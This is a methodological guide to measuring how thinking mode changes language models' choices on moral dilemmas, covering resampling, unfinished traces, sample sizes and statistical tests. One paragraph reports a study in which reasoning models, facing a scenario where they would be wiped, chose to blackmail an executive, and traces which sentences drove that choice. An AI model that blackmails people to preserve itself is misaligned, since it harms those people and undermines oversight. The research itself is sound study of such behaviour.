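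Generating the first quarter of a trace once and letting the model finish it 20 times saves money. It fails if the model tends to settle on a choice within that quarter, because the 20 answers then share most of their randomness.

With an open-weight model, the experimenter can measure the split by drawing two answers from each completed trace. In the example, two answers from the same trace disagree about 2% of the time, compared with 48% for answers from different traces. If the two rates are similar in a real experiment, the trace has little influence on the choice.

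*From Noisy Traces to Stable Gradients* (2025) offers indirect evidence that reasoning traces add variation. Responses with thinking varied more in length and overall probability than responses without it. The model's tokens were also harder to predict in the trace than in the final answer, by a factor of 1.15 to 1.73 on a standard measure of surprise. Neither result measures how much the model's choices vary.

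### What resampling shows about where a choice is settled

Researchers locate the decision in a trace in two main ways. They can stop the model at some point and force an immediate answer, which shows what it would choose without further reasoning. They can also resample, letting the model continue from that point many times and counting its final answers, to estimate which choice it is likely to reach.

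*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) compared resampling with forced answers on ten mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model solved 25% to 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, 144 sentences long on average, and ran 100 continuations from each sentence. In one trace, the model was heading for a wrong answer until sentence 13, where it decided to check by converting the number to decimal. Resampling showed a sharp rise in correct answers at that sentence, but forced answers did not show this rise because the model had not yet done the calculation.

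Across the 20 traces, resampling sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt changed the final answer most. With forced answers, calculations ranked as most influential instead, though they often just carried out an earlier plan.

The closest evidence on value choices comes from *Thought Branches*, in which Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) gave four reasoning models a scenario where an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. For each model, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, even when the model never returned to the idea. Sentences in which the model planned the blackmail had a larger effect. Because every starting trace ended in blackmail, the results may not apply to traces in which the model considered blackmail and rejected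 it.

In the same study, Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job candidates, and it said yes 46% of the time on average across eight prompts. When a trace contained the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model answered no 99% of the time. But the sentence had a very small causal effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. An experimenter who searches traces for phrases that predict a choice will mostly find sentences like this one.

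A model's choice can depend on many sentences in its reasoning. Macar and colleagues also gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They then put progressively longer openings of the resulting traces into prompts without the hint. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, as many slightly biased steps added up.

How early a model seems to decide depends heavily on how a decision is defined. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, forced an answer after every sentence and looked for the largest jump in confidence. In gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, this jump was typically 4.6 times the next largest. It came 43% to 68% of the way through the trace, compared with 13% to 23% for a Gemma 4 model. But the study kept only traces in which reasoning had raised confidence by at least 0.5, which favours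 large jumps.

Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, looked for the first reasoning step after which a model gave the correct answer if forced to answer. In six of eight combinations of model and mathematics test, the median was the first step. This measure ignores later changes in the answer. It also starts after the first step, so it can't distinguish a decisive first step from a problem that the model could solve without reasoning. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used a stricter rule on arithmetic problems, under which an early correct answer didn't count if a wrong one followed. By that rule, models settled on the correct answer near the end of the trace.

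Even under one definition of settling, the point at which a model settles on an answer varies a lot between traces. Gonzàlez I Català and colleagues tested 16 models on four sets of mathematics and science questions. They counted a model as settled once one answer kept a probability of at least 0.8 until the end of the trace. The settling point varied more between traces by the same model on the same test than the average settling point varied between models or tests. Some of this spread is noise, because they estimated each probability from 16 continuations, which gives a standard error of 0.1 for an estimate of 0.8. Higher temperatures delayed settling on average.

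A model may even settle on an answer before the trace begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would call a tool by reading its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. Those activations are essentially the same each time the model reads the same prompt. If they fully determined a choice, repeated traces would almost always reach the same answer. Answers to contested dilemmas do vary, so those choices must depend partly on the trace.

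Most of these studies used problems with right answers, so their percentages are poor guides to how early a model settles a dilemma. But repeating the whole response, with a new trace each time, gives the right estimate whether the model decides in the first sentence or the last.

### When a trace produces no usable answer

Some traces reach the token limit before the model answers. Others loop, end in a refusal or give an answer that the program can't read. Responses in thinking mode are more likely to reach the limit or loop because they are longer.

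*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) shows how much these losses can differ between models. The study had two models reason about what was at stake before choosing between actions, one of which broke a moral norm. With a limit of 512 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B finished its reasoning in 90% of responses and OLMo 3 7B in 8%. These were ordinary models prompted to reason, but a thinking mode with a low limit would have the same problem.

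Reblitz-Richardson forced an answer wherever the reasoning stopped. This avoids missing data, but the choice after limited reasoning may differ from the one the model would have made if it had finished. When OLMo could use 2,048 tokens on 16 of the scenarios, its decision matched the forced one on 12 and changed on the other 4, in both directions.

Stopping a text midway can also affect the answer by itself, so the study included a control task in which the model restated the situation without judging it. For OLMo, cutting this restatement short raised the probability of the norm-breaking action by 0.034. Reasoning about the stakes lowered that probability by 0.077 compared with the full restatement and by 0.112 compared with the shortened one.

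Dropping unfinished traces is worse if the model needs more tokens to reach one option than the other. Suppose reasoning has no effect and the model chooses A 60% of the time in both modes. In thinking mode, 4% of the traces that would end in A reach the token limit first, compared with 19% of those that would end in B, perhaps because the model takes longer to justify B. Then 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 10% of traces are unfinished, and A's share of the finished ones is 0.576 / 0.9 = 64%. In non-thinking mode no responses are cut off, so A's share stays at 60%, and the experimenter measures a difference of 4 percentage points between the modes even though reasoning had no effect.

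Even if both modes lose the same share of answers, the comparison may still be biased, since each mode may lose different kinds of answers. The bias disappears only if the missing answers would have split the same way as the observed ones, or if the two modes' biases happen to cancel.

### Bounds on the choice probability

In a real experiment, nobody knows where the unfinished traces were heading. But the experimenter can work out the most extreme possibilities. If 10% of traces are unfinished and 64% of the finished ones choose A, then A accounts for 0.9 × 0.64 = 57.6% of all traces so far. If every unfinished trace would have ended in B, the true rate is 57.6%. If every one would have ended in A, it is 67.6%. In general, if a share m of samples is missing and a share r of the others chooses A, the true rate lies between

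(1 − m) × r and (1 − m) × r + m

The distance between the bounds is m, so reducing the losses to 1% narrows the range to one percentage point. If non-thinking mode is at 60% with no losses, the mode difference in the example lies between −2.4 and +7.6 points, so even its direction is uncertain. If both modes have losses, the lowest possible difference is the lower bound for thinking mode minus the upper bound for non-thinking mode, and the highest is the upper bound for thinking mode minus the lower bound for non-thinking mode.

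These bounds account only for the missing answers, and sampling error widens them. With 1,000 traces of one item, adding a 95% margin at each end would extend the range for thinking mode from 57.6–67.6% to about 54.5–70.5%.

Sometimes too few answers are missing to change the conclusion. Reblitz-Richardson gave GPT-OSS-20B 264 scenarios in which following an approval rule would let an absent third party come to harm. After reasoning, six responses had no identifiable choice because three traces reached the limit and three gave no letter. The model broke the rule to prevent the harm in 65 of the other 258, so the share across all 264 lies between 24.6% and 26.9%. Without reasoning, it did so in at least 140 of the 264 (53%), a gap that missing answers can't explain. Part of the gap could come from the method, since the study used the letter the model favoured across eight option orders without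 reasoning, but one sampled answer with reasoning.

### Handling each kind of loss

1. Run a pilot in thinking mode with the highest token limit the provider allows, then set the limit well above the longest normal trace. On many APIs the limit covers the trace and the answer together.
2. Use the logged stop reasons to separate responses that reached the limit from finished ones that the program couldn't read.
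3. If too many traces are unfinished, raise the limit and run all the samples again. With open weights, the experimenter can instead continue each saved trace from where it stopped, at the same sampling settings.
4. Re-read unreadable answers without guessing. The person or program doing this should not know which mode produced them.
5. Report the number of unfinished, looping, refused and unreadable responses in each mode, and check whether a few items account for most of them.
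6. Calculate the bounds for each item and average them, so that an item with many losses keeps its full weight.

If the experimenter replaces each unfinished trace by retrying until one finishes, the sample has the same bias as one that leaves out unfinished traces. In the example above, retrying would again give 64% for A.

A higher limit may not help with loops, because a trace that repeats itself indefinitely never reaches a choice. Reporting "no answer" as a separate outcome makes more sense than asking what the model would have chosen. If loops appear only in thinking mode, they are a real difference between the modes, but not evidence that reasoning favours either option.

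*CORDA* (2026), a test of moral reasoning, counts a refusal as a choice of the default outcome, which is what happens if nobody acts. This is reasonable for studying the outcome of the model's response, but it can make the model's preference appear to change when only its refusal rate has. Suppose the model's clear answers are evenly split between pulling a lever and leaving it alone, both with and without thinking. If it refuses 20% of the time without thinking and never with thinking, the share of "pull" answers rises from 40% to 50% only because the refusals stopped.

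For free-text answers, Reblitz-Richardson's program looked for a marked answer or a clear single choice and left hedged replies unclassified. Two language models from different companies checked 200 real replies from each main run, with extra weight on those that were hard for the program to classify. The program's classifications matched theirs on at least 99% of replies in the largest of those runs. An experimenter should check a similar sample from each mode, because a program that works well on one-letter answers may misclassify a long discussion.

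### Why trace length is not an experimental condition

Trace lengths vary even at one setting, but comparing the choices in short and long thinking-mode samples can't show the effect of longer reasoning. The experimenter did not choose the lengths, so whatever made a trace long may also have affected the choice.

A model's choice can determine the length of its reasoning trace. Suppose a model picks A or B in its first sentence, each half the time, then writes 200 tokens to justify A or 600 to justify B. All the short traces would end in A and all the long ones in B, but making the model reason for longer would not change its choice, because it has already decided by the end of the first sentence.

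Uncertainty can also lengthen a trace. Scalena and colleagues found that when gpt-oss-20b solved mathematics problems, traces in which it favoured another answer along the way averaged 688 tokens, while those that went straight to the final answer averaged 306. If a model switches between options more often on evenly balanced dilemmas, its choices will be less consistent in long traces even if the extra text has no effect on them.

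Zhai and colleagues sorted 450 solutions to 150 mathematics problems by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy peaked at 93% among fairly short solutions and fell to 44% in the longest tenth. Harder problems tend to produce longer traces, so this doesn't show that extra reasoning caused the errors. Some of the longest traces may also have failed because they reached the study's limit of 8,192 tokens. A Qwen3 thinking model was still right 84% of the time in its longest tenth. Zhai and colleagues suggest that a long trace is a sign of difficulty in DeepSeek-R1 but closer to usual behavior in Qwen3.

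To test the effect of more reasoning, the experimenter has to assign the effort level or token budget at random before the model responds, then compare all samples by their assigned level. Reblitz-Richardson did this in part by running Llama 3.1 with budgets of 64 and 512 tokens. Compared with the restatement task, reasoning lowered the probability of the norm-breaking action by 0.205 with 64 tokens and 0.350 with 512. The 64-token budget had no clear effect on OLMo. A strict budget also cuts off some traces, so the comparison mixes the effect of less reasoning with the effect of interruption. An effort setting avoids most of this problem if the token limit is high enough for the model to finish at every level.

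## Choosing how many items and how many repeated samples

With a fixed budget, an experimenter can test more dilemmas or sample more responses to each one. The better choice depends on how much the effect of reasoning varies between dilemmas and how much the model's answers vary within each one. Measuring either requires several samples per dilemma, both with and without reasoning, so the experimenter should plan to estimate a distribution of choices for each dilemma rather than collect a single answer.

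### A distribution for each item and mode

Scherrer and colleagues set the pattern in 2023 with a survey of 28 models on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios and 687 clear ones. At temperature 1, they sampled each ambiguous scenario ten times in each of its six forms and each clear one five times per form. From these samples they estimated the probability of each action and the entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its choices:

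H = −Σ p(action) × log₂ p(action)

With two actions, entropy is 0 if the model always picks the same one, 0.72 for an 80/20 split and 1 for a 50/50 split.

A model can reach an overall 50/50 split by dividing its answers evenly on every form of the question, or by always picking one action on three forms and the other action on the other three. Scherrer and colleagues distinguished these cases by also measuring entropy within each form and consistency between forms. Some small models were unsure overall, even on clear scenarios. Of these, OpenAI's gave firm answers that changed with the form of the question, while Google's and BigScience's were unsure on every form. A reasoning experiment needs both measures too, because reasoning could make a model more decided about a dilemma or only less sensitive to how the question is put.

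*ABHBench* (2026) samples a model repeatedly under every order of a dilemma's two to four options, up to 24 in all. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) avoids sampling by reading the probability of each point on a seven-point answer scale from the model's first token, which works only when the model answers without a reasoning trace.

### Single answers and the cost of repeats

Although each user sees only one answer, the distribution of answers matters because many people may ask the same question. If thinking raises the probability that a model advises breaking a promise from 0.1 to 0.4, about 300 more people in every 1,000 will receive that advice, even though the most likely answer stays the same.

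With enough samples, even a difference too small to matter can become statistically significant. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, imagines two models that have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each of 100 true/false questions correctly. With one answer per question, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so the gap would be too small to detect. With enough answers per question, any gap would become statistically significant, however small. Wang concludes that researchers need a separate standard for how large a difference matters. In a value experiment, they should choose the smallest difference between reasoning and non-reasoning modes worth detecting before they collect the samples.

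Repeated sampling also costs money, but the total can be small. Sampling 100 items ten times in each of the two modes takes 2,000 calls for one model, fewer than the 3,000 that Madur attempted across five models. At an average of one cent per call, this would cost $20. A model that writes long traces would cost more.

Collecting only one response per prompt saves money but can make the rest of the experiment worthless. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) collected 12,000 responses to a task about finding new uses for plastic bottles. Repeating the same prompt on the same model accounted for between 11% and 34% of the variance. The share may differ for moral dilemmas, but a comparison based on single responses cannot measure it.

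### Pairing the two modes

In a paired experiment, the model answers each item in both modes, with the same wording and option order, and the experimenter subtracts one result from the other. An item on which the model strongly favours one option in both modes adds little to the variance of the difference.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, an early guide to statistics for language-model tests, shows how much pairing helps. If x and y are an item's choice probabilities in the two modes and there are n items, then

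paired variance = unpaired variance − 2 × Cov(x, y) / n

Suppose the choice probabilities have a variance of 0.15 across items in each mode and a covariance of 0.145 between modes, and that the variance of a single sample within an item averages 0.10. With ten samples per item in each mode, testing the modes on separate sets of 100 items would give a standard error of 5.7 percentage points for the difference between them. Testing both modes on the same 100 items would reduce it to 1.7 points.

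Reasoning can change how much option order affects a model's answers, so using the same order in both modes isn't enough to control for it. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* found that Claude Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the option printed last, measured on a scale from −1 to 1, shrank from 0.13 without thinking to 0.02 at maximum reasoning. But reasoning doesn't reliably remove such effects. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that four reasoning models were still sensitive to the order of the response and the placement of instructions.

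Suppose being listed first raises an option's choice probability by 0.10 in non-thinking mode and 0.02 in thinking mode. If option A always comes first, the experimenter will measure a 0.08 drop in A's choice probability from non-thinking to thinking mode, even though the model's preference between A and B hasn't changed. Counterbalancing, or listing A first in half of each item's samples and second in the other half, cancels the effect in both modes. It works best with an even number of samples per item.

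The experimenter can also spread the samples over several wordings. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats differences between wordings as noise that averaging reduces, as long as the wordings measure the same thing and keep the same answer format.

The measured effect of reasoning can depend on the answer format. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias*, going from no thinking to maximum reasoning moved Claude Opus 5's yes/no answers towards the cost-benefit option by 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1 (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.47), but its numerical ratings of the same dilemmas hardly moved (−0.02, interval −0.05 to 0.02). Averaging the two formats would hide this difference, so the experimenter should report them separately.

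Paired calls should also run close together in time. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that performance follows daily and weekly cycles, so repeated calls may not come from one stable distribution. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), every model's scores differed more between consecutive days than between two runs on the same day. The order of the items also changed from day to day, which may explain part of the difference.

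A simple schedule keeps such changes out of the comparison. The experimenter makes a list of pairs, each with one thinking call and one non-thinking call for the same item, wording and option order. They shuffle the list, then send the two calls in each pair in random order, within a few minutes of each other.

### Why a shared seed does not pair the samples

Giving both calls the same random seed may be another way to pair them. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) show in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* that this can work for two similar models. Both models use the same random numbers at each position in the text, so they tend to pick the same token when their probabilities are close. Suppose two models give a one-token answer A with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. Independent samples would disagree 46% of the time, but with a suitable sampler, samples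 that share random numbers would disagree only 10% of the time.

In experiments, sharing random numbers reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75% for closely related models. For very different models, the scores were almost uncorrelated and the saving disappeared.

Sharing a random seed is unlikely to help when comparing two modes of one model, even though they use the same weights. Thinking mode uses its early random draws on the reasoning trace, so the two answers depend on different random numbers, much as they would with different seeds.

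Each call should have its own seed or none, because repeats of an item that share a seed may come out identical. Sharing a seed across items can also bias the results. For example, if a sampler picks A whenever its random number is below the probability of A, a draw of 0.3 would produce A on every item where that probability is above 0.3. The errors would then push many items in the same direction instead of cancelling out.

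### The variance of the average mode difference

Suppose the experimenter takes K independent samples per mode on each of n items. For item i, the estimated mode difference is the share of thinking samples that choose A minus the share of non-thinking samples that do. If the true choice probabilities are pᵢ(think) and pᵢ(non), sampling gives this estimate a variance of

pᵢ(think)(1 − pᵢ(think)) / K + pᵢ(non)(1 − pᵢ(non)) / K

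The true mode difference also varies from item to item. Let τ² be the variance of the true differences, and let σ²(think) and σ²(non) be the averages of p(1 − p) over items in each mode. The two sources of variation are independent, so their variances add. Averaging over n independent items divides the total by n:

Var(D) = (τ² + (σ²(think) + σ²(non)) / K) / n

Miller gives the same formula for comparing two models. The table applies it to 100 items with τ² = 0.01 and a within-item variance of 0.10 in each mode. Power is the probability that a two-sided test at the 5% level detects a true difference of 5 points.

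| Samples per mode (K) | Standard error | Power for a 5-point difference | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 points | 19% | 12.8 points |
| 3 | 2.8 points | 44% | 7.8 points |
| 10 | 1.7 points | 82% | 4.9 points |
| 30 | 1.3 points | 97% | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 1.0 point | over 99% | 2.8 points |

Drawing more samples per item reduces only the within-item part of the variance. If the conclusion concerns only these 100 items, the experimenter can leave out the between-item variance, τ², and the standard error at K = 10 falls to 1.4 points. The standard error for a claim about moral dilemmas in general has to include τ².

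Studies can appear to disagree about whether repeated runs are worthwhile. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 between repeated scores on the same coding problem. At those values, even unlimited repeats would reduce the standard error of a model's average score by at most 23%. But Wang compared pairs of models on many tests and found that the noise from resampling answers usually exceeds the noise from the choice of questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the questions was typically less than half that from the answers.

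Pairing explains most of this gap. In the example above, variation between items makes up 60% of the variance in a single mode (0.15 out of 0.25). Subtracting one mode from the other removes most of that variation, so it makes up only 5% of the variance of the difference (0.01 out of 0.21). Repeated samples therefore help much more with comparing the two modes than with measuring either one alone.

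All of Wang's data come from tests with right answers. In value dilemmas, reasoning could shift the model's choices strongly in one direction on some items and in the opposite direction on others, which would make τ² much larger and repeated samples less useful.

### Estimating the variances in a pilot

A pilot run with about 30 items and five samples per mode can provide rough values for the formula. The estimated within-item variance in each mode is the average over items of p̂(1 − p̂) × K / (K − 1), where p̂ is the observed share of A on an item and K is the number of samples per item in that mode.

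Estimating sampling noise from individual questions is far more precise than estimating it from the average scores of whole runs. In Wang's simulation of five runs of 100 evenly balanced questions, the estimate from run averages had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from individual questions.

The variance of the observed mode differences overestimates τ² because it includes sampling noise. With three samples per mode in the example, it would average 0.01 + 0.20 / 3 = 0.077, almost eight times the true τ² of 0.01. An experimenter who used this value might conclude that more samples were pointless. Subtracting the two within-item variances, each divided by K, corrects the estimate. In a test by Wang with five samples per question, omitting this correction produced an error of about 70% even with 2,000 questions.

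An estimate of τ² from 30 items is still imprecise and may be negative, so planning for a range of values is safer. If τ² were 0.05 instead of 0.01, an experimenter with 100 items could not detect a 5-point difference with 80% power, however many samples they took. They would need at least 157 items.

### When more items beat more samples

For a fixed number of calls, adding equally suitable new items always reduces the standard error at least as much as repeating old ones. With 1,000 samples per mode, 100 items sampled ten times give a standard error of 1.7 points, while 1,000 items sampled once give 1.4. The gain is small because most of the noise is within items. If τ² is 0.05, the same change reduces the standard error from 2.6 to 1.6 points.

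Sampling each item only once has drawbacks, however. The experimenter can't estimate the within-item variance or tell which dilemmas reasoning affected. Good items may also be expensive to write. Including that expense, the most efficient number of samples per mode is

K = √( ((σ²(think) + σ²(non)) / τ²) × (cost of an item / cost of a pair of calls) )

Suppose writing and checking an item costs $1 and a pair of calls costs $0.02. With the variances in the example, K = √(20 × 50), or about 32. If the items come free from an existing dataset, it's better to use as many of them as possible, with a few samples each.

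*Decomposing Yes-No Bias* is an extreme case of repetition. It used 1.35 million model calls, but its main analysis covers only 18 dilemmas and treats the dilemma as the unit of evidence. If τ² is 0.01, no number of calls can reduce the standard error for 18 items below 2.4 points. The repeats are still useful for describing how the models respond to those particular dilemmas.

The two modes don't need the same number of samples. If a thinking call costs nine times as much as a non-thinking call and the variances are equal, the experimenter should take three times as many non-thinking samples. For each item, 8 thinking and 24 non-thinking samples cost slightly less than 10 of each and reduce the within-item part of the variance from 0.020 to 0.017. The experimenter should spread the extra non-thinking calls over the same period as the paired calls.

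### Samples needed to detect a 5-point difference

To have 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. This is the sum of 1.96, for the significance level, and 0.84, for the power. If δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, the required number of samples per mode is

K = (σ²(think) + σ²(non)) / (nδ² / 2.8² − τ²)

With 100 items and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.20 / (0.0319 − 0.01) = 9.1, so the experimenter needs ten samples per mode. The next table gives the result for other numbers of items, with the same variances.

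| Items | Samples per item in each mode | Total calls |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 34 | 3,400 |
| 100 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 200 | 4 | 1,600 |
| 400 | 2 | 1,600 |
| 660 | 1 | 1,320 |

With 31 items or fewer, the denominator is negative, so no number of samples is enough. Close dilemmas require more samples. If the model splits 50/50 on every item in both modes, the within-item variances rise to about 0.25 each, and 100 items need 23 samples per mode instead of 10.

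Miller works through a case with more variation between items, using 198 questions, τ² = 1/9 and within-item variances of 1/6. Increasing K from 1 to 10 reduces the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. By the same formula, unlimited samples would reduce it only to 6.6 points, so detecting a 5-point difference would require more questions.

### Items that are variants of each other

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but many test sets contain several versions of the same story, and another version adds less information than a new story. Madur's 100 scenarios include ten pairs of paraphrases and ten stories in three demographic versions each, so they contain only 70 separate stories.

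*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) measured how much this overlap reduces precision on mathematics problems. A model's score had a standard deviation across possible test sets of 2.65 points when 100 problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.24 points when they came from only ten. For software tasks, however, taking 40 tasks from eight sources, five from each, made the score no less precise.

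For a comparison between modes, the experimenter needs to know how similar the effect of reasoning is within a story. Let m be the number of versions per story and ρ the correlation between their true mode differences. The variance becomes

Var(D) = (τ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) + (σ²(think) + σ²(non)) / K) / n

Suppose the 100 items consist of ten stories with ten versions each, and ρ = 0.74. In the example with ten samples per mode, the standard error rises from 1.7 to 3.1 points. Taking more samples can't reduce it below 2.8 points, so the experimenter needs more stories to reduce it further.

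The analysis should group the versions of each story when calculating the standard error. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that grouping questions by passage tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

### Why distances are too large when samples are few

The average difference between modes is correct on average even with one sample per item, because positive and negative errors cancel. Errors can't cancel in a distance, because it ignores their sign. For two options, the distance is commonly the absolute difference between the two observed shares.

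Suppose the model chooses A with probability 0.5 in both modes and the experimenter takes three samples from each. The two modes give the same number of A answers with probability 20/64. They differ by one answer with probability 30/64, by two with probability 12/64 and by three with probability 2/64. The average distance is therefore

(30 × 1 + 12 × 2 + 2 × 3) / (64 × 3) = 0.31

This is 31 percentage points, even though the two distributions are identical. Averaging over more items makes the figure more precise but no smaller. Only taking more samples per item reduces it, to about 18 points with 10 samples per mode and 6 points with 100.

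When samples are few, estimates of the divergence between two distributions, which Scherrer and colleagues used to measure consistency between forms, are also too high, while estimates of entropy are too low. For example, three samples from a 50/50 distribution have an average entropy of 0.69 bits instead of 1, so comparing ten samples in one mode with three in the other could make the second mode look more decisive.

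A simple remedy is to square the difference and subtract the part that sampling noise adds. If p̂ and q̂ are the observed shares of A in the two modes, with K samples each, the corrected value for an item is

(p̂ − q̂)² − (p̂(1 − p̂) + q̂(1 − q̂)) / (K − 1)

For example, if all three thinking samples choose A and one of the three non-thinking samples does, the uncorrected squared difference is 0.44 and the corrected value is 0.33. The average of the corrected values over many items is an unbiased estimate of the true mean squared difference, which equals the excess flip rate. The correction requires at least two samples per mode.

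Some items will have negative values, such as −0.22 when two of three samples choose A in both modes. The experimenter should keep these values, because replacing them with zero would make the average too high again. If the final average is positive, its square root gives a typical size for the change. An average of 0.0225 corresponds to a shift of 15 percentage points.

An experimenter using another distance can calculate it, for each mode, between two independent sets of K samples from that mode. This shows how large the distance tends to be from sampling noise alone. Subtracting that figure only approximately corrects for the noise, because noise adds less to an absolute distance when the true difference is large.

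## Choosing a statistical test for the difference between modes

A statistical test produces a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when p is below 0.05. Different tests can give very different p-values for the same samples and all be correct, because "no effect" can mean no effect on the dilemmas in the experiment, on dilemmas of that kind, or in language models in general. The experimenter should therefore write down which of these claims is being tested before choosing a test.

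| Claim | Independent unit | Suitable tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning changed this model's choices on these items | The sample | Fisher's exact test on each item, or shuffling answers between modes within each item |
| Reasoning changes this model's choices on items of this kind, on average | The item, or the story if several items share one | McNemar, paired t, Wilcoxon, sign-flip, bootstrap, mixed-effects regression |
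| Reasoning changes the choices of models in general | The model or model family | Paired tests with one difference per model |

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated samples of the same item as if they were independent items. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) gives an example with two rats from a population whose true mean on some measure is 50. Each rat is measured ten times. Treating all 20 measurements as independent gives p = 0.00000027 for a difference from 50, while averaging each rat's measurements first gives p = 0.29. More measurements of these two rats would make their averages more precise but provide no information about other rats.

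The same thing can happen with dilemmas. Suppose reasoning raises the choice probability by 0.3 on half of all dilemmas and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, so the average effect is zero. An experimenter picks ten dilemmas at random, samples each 100 times per mode and pools the answers. The pooled test would give a significant result about two times in three, because ten random dilemmas usually don't split evenly between the two halves. Taking more samples of each dilemma would make false positives more common.

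Pooling can still be right for a narrower claim. Jordan writes in *Population sampling affects pseudoreplication* (2018) that "whether a study is pseudoreplicated depends on its scope". Repeated measurements of one mouse are independent evidence about that mouse, but not about mice in general. Wang's example for language models is a driving test with published questions, where only that fixed set of questions matters.

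### Claims about the items in the experiment

Suppose a model answers ten dilemmas ten times in each mode. On two dilemmas, it chooses A twice without thinking and nine times with thinking. On the other eight, it chooses A five times in each mode. The average difference between modes is (0.7 + 0.7) / 10 = 0.14.

Pooling all the answers gives 44 choices of A out of 100 without thinking and 58 out of 100 with thinking. If the modes were the same, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.51 × 0.49 / 100) = 0.071. The observed difference of 0.14 is 1.98 standard errors, so p = 0.048. A chi-square test on the pooled counts is equivalent. Some software adds a continuity correction by default, which raises p to 0.066, so this result is borderline at best.

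Pooling is acceptable for testing whether the average changed on these ten dilemmas, because every dilemma has the same number of samples in each mode. If one mode had lost more samples on some dilemmas than on others, the pooled shares would weight the dilemmas differently in the two modes, and the experimenter would need to compare the modes within each dilemma.

Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. To test whether reasoning changed anything on these dilemmas, the experimenter can shuffle each dilemma's 20 answers at random between the two modes and add up the squared differences between modes across all dilemmas. Repeating this thousands of times shows how large the total gets by chance. In the example, about 4.7% of shuffles give a total at least as large as the observed one, so p is about 0.047. This result doesn't identify which dilemmas changed.

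Fisher's exact test can be applied to each dilemma separately. On each dilemma where the answers shifted between modes, 11 of the 20 answers were A, with 9 in one mode and 2 in the other. There are 167,960 ways to place 11 A answers among 20 samples, and 920 of them give a split at least this uneven. The p-value is therefore 920 / 167,960 = 0.0055.

Testing ten dilemmas makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance than testing one, so the experimenter has to correct for this. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of reported findings that are false. In outline, it sorts the p-values from lowest to highest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. The two lowest values are equal here, so both become 0.0055 × 10 / 2 ≈ 0.027 and remain significant. Holm's procedure is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false finding. It multiplies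 the lowest p-value by ten, which gives 0.055 and narrowly misses significance.

Correcting for multiple comparisons makes a difference on any one dilemma harder to detect as the number of dilemmas grows. If the same two dilemmas had shifted in a set of 100, the Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted p-value would be 0.27. Claims about individual dilemmas therefore need more samples per dilemma in a larger set.

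Reasoning may also have changed the model's choices on the other eight dilemmas. If the model chose A five times out of ten in each mode, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between modes runs from about −37 to +37 percentage points. An experimenter could say that reasoning changed the model's choices on two dilemmas, but couldn't rule out changes on the rest.

### Claims about items of this kind

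To generalise to other dilemmas, the experimenter computes one mode difference per item and tests those differences. The paired t-test divides their average by its standard error. In the example, the ten differences have a standard deviation of 0.295, so the standard error is 0.295 / √10 = 0.093 and t = 0.14 / 0.093 = 1.5. With nine degrees of freedom, p = 0.17. The test requires the items to be independent and numerous enough that the average difference is roughly normally distributed.

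A sign-flip permutation test does not assume normality. If reasoning had no effect, an item's difference would be as likely to be −0.7 as +0.7. The test tries every combination of signs and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. Flipping the eight zeros changes nothing, so only four combinations matter. Two give an average of 0.14 or −0.14 and two give zero, so p = 2/4 = 0.5. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software library that tries all combinations for up to 12 items and a random selection for larger sets.

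The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the non-zero differences by size and compares the ranks of the increases with those of the decreases. It also gives 0.5 here, since only two differences remain. Using ranks reduces the influence of a few extreme items, but the result may not reflect the average difference. Suppose thinking raises the choice probability by 0.7 on 10 dilemmas and lowers it by 0.05 on 90. The average rises by 0.025, but the Wilcoxon test would give strong evidence of a decrease. The test suits a claim about the typical item when the differences are roughly symmetric.

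The t-test gives a lower p-value than the sign-flip test because it counts the eight zeros as evidence that differences vary little between items. The zeros don't affect the sign-flip test because flipping the sign of a zero changes nothing. With two large differences and eight zeros, the average is far from normally distributed, so the t-test's p-value of 0.17 is less reliable. In a real experiment, noise would make most of the eight zeros slightly positive or negative, and the two p-values would probably be closer.

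| Test | Claim it addresses | p |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled chi-square | The average changed on these ten dilemmas | 0.048 |
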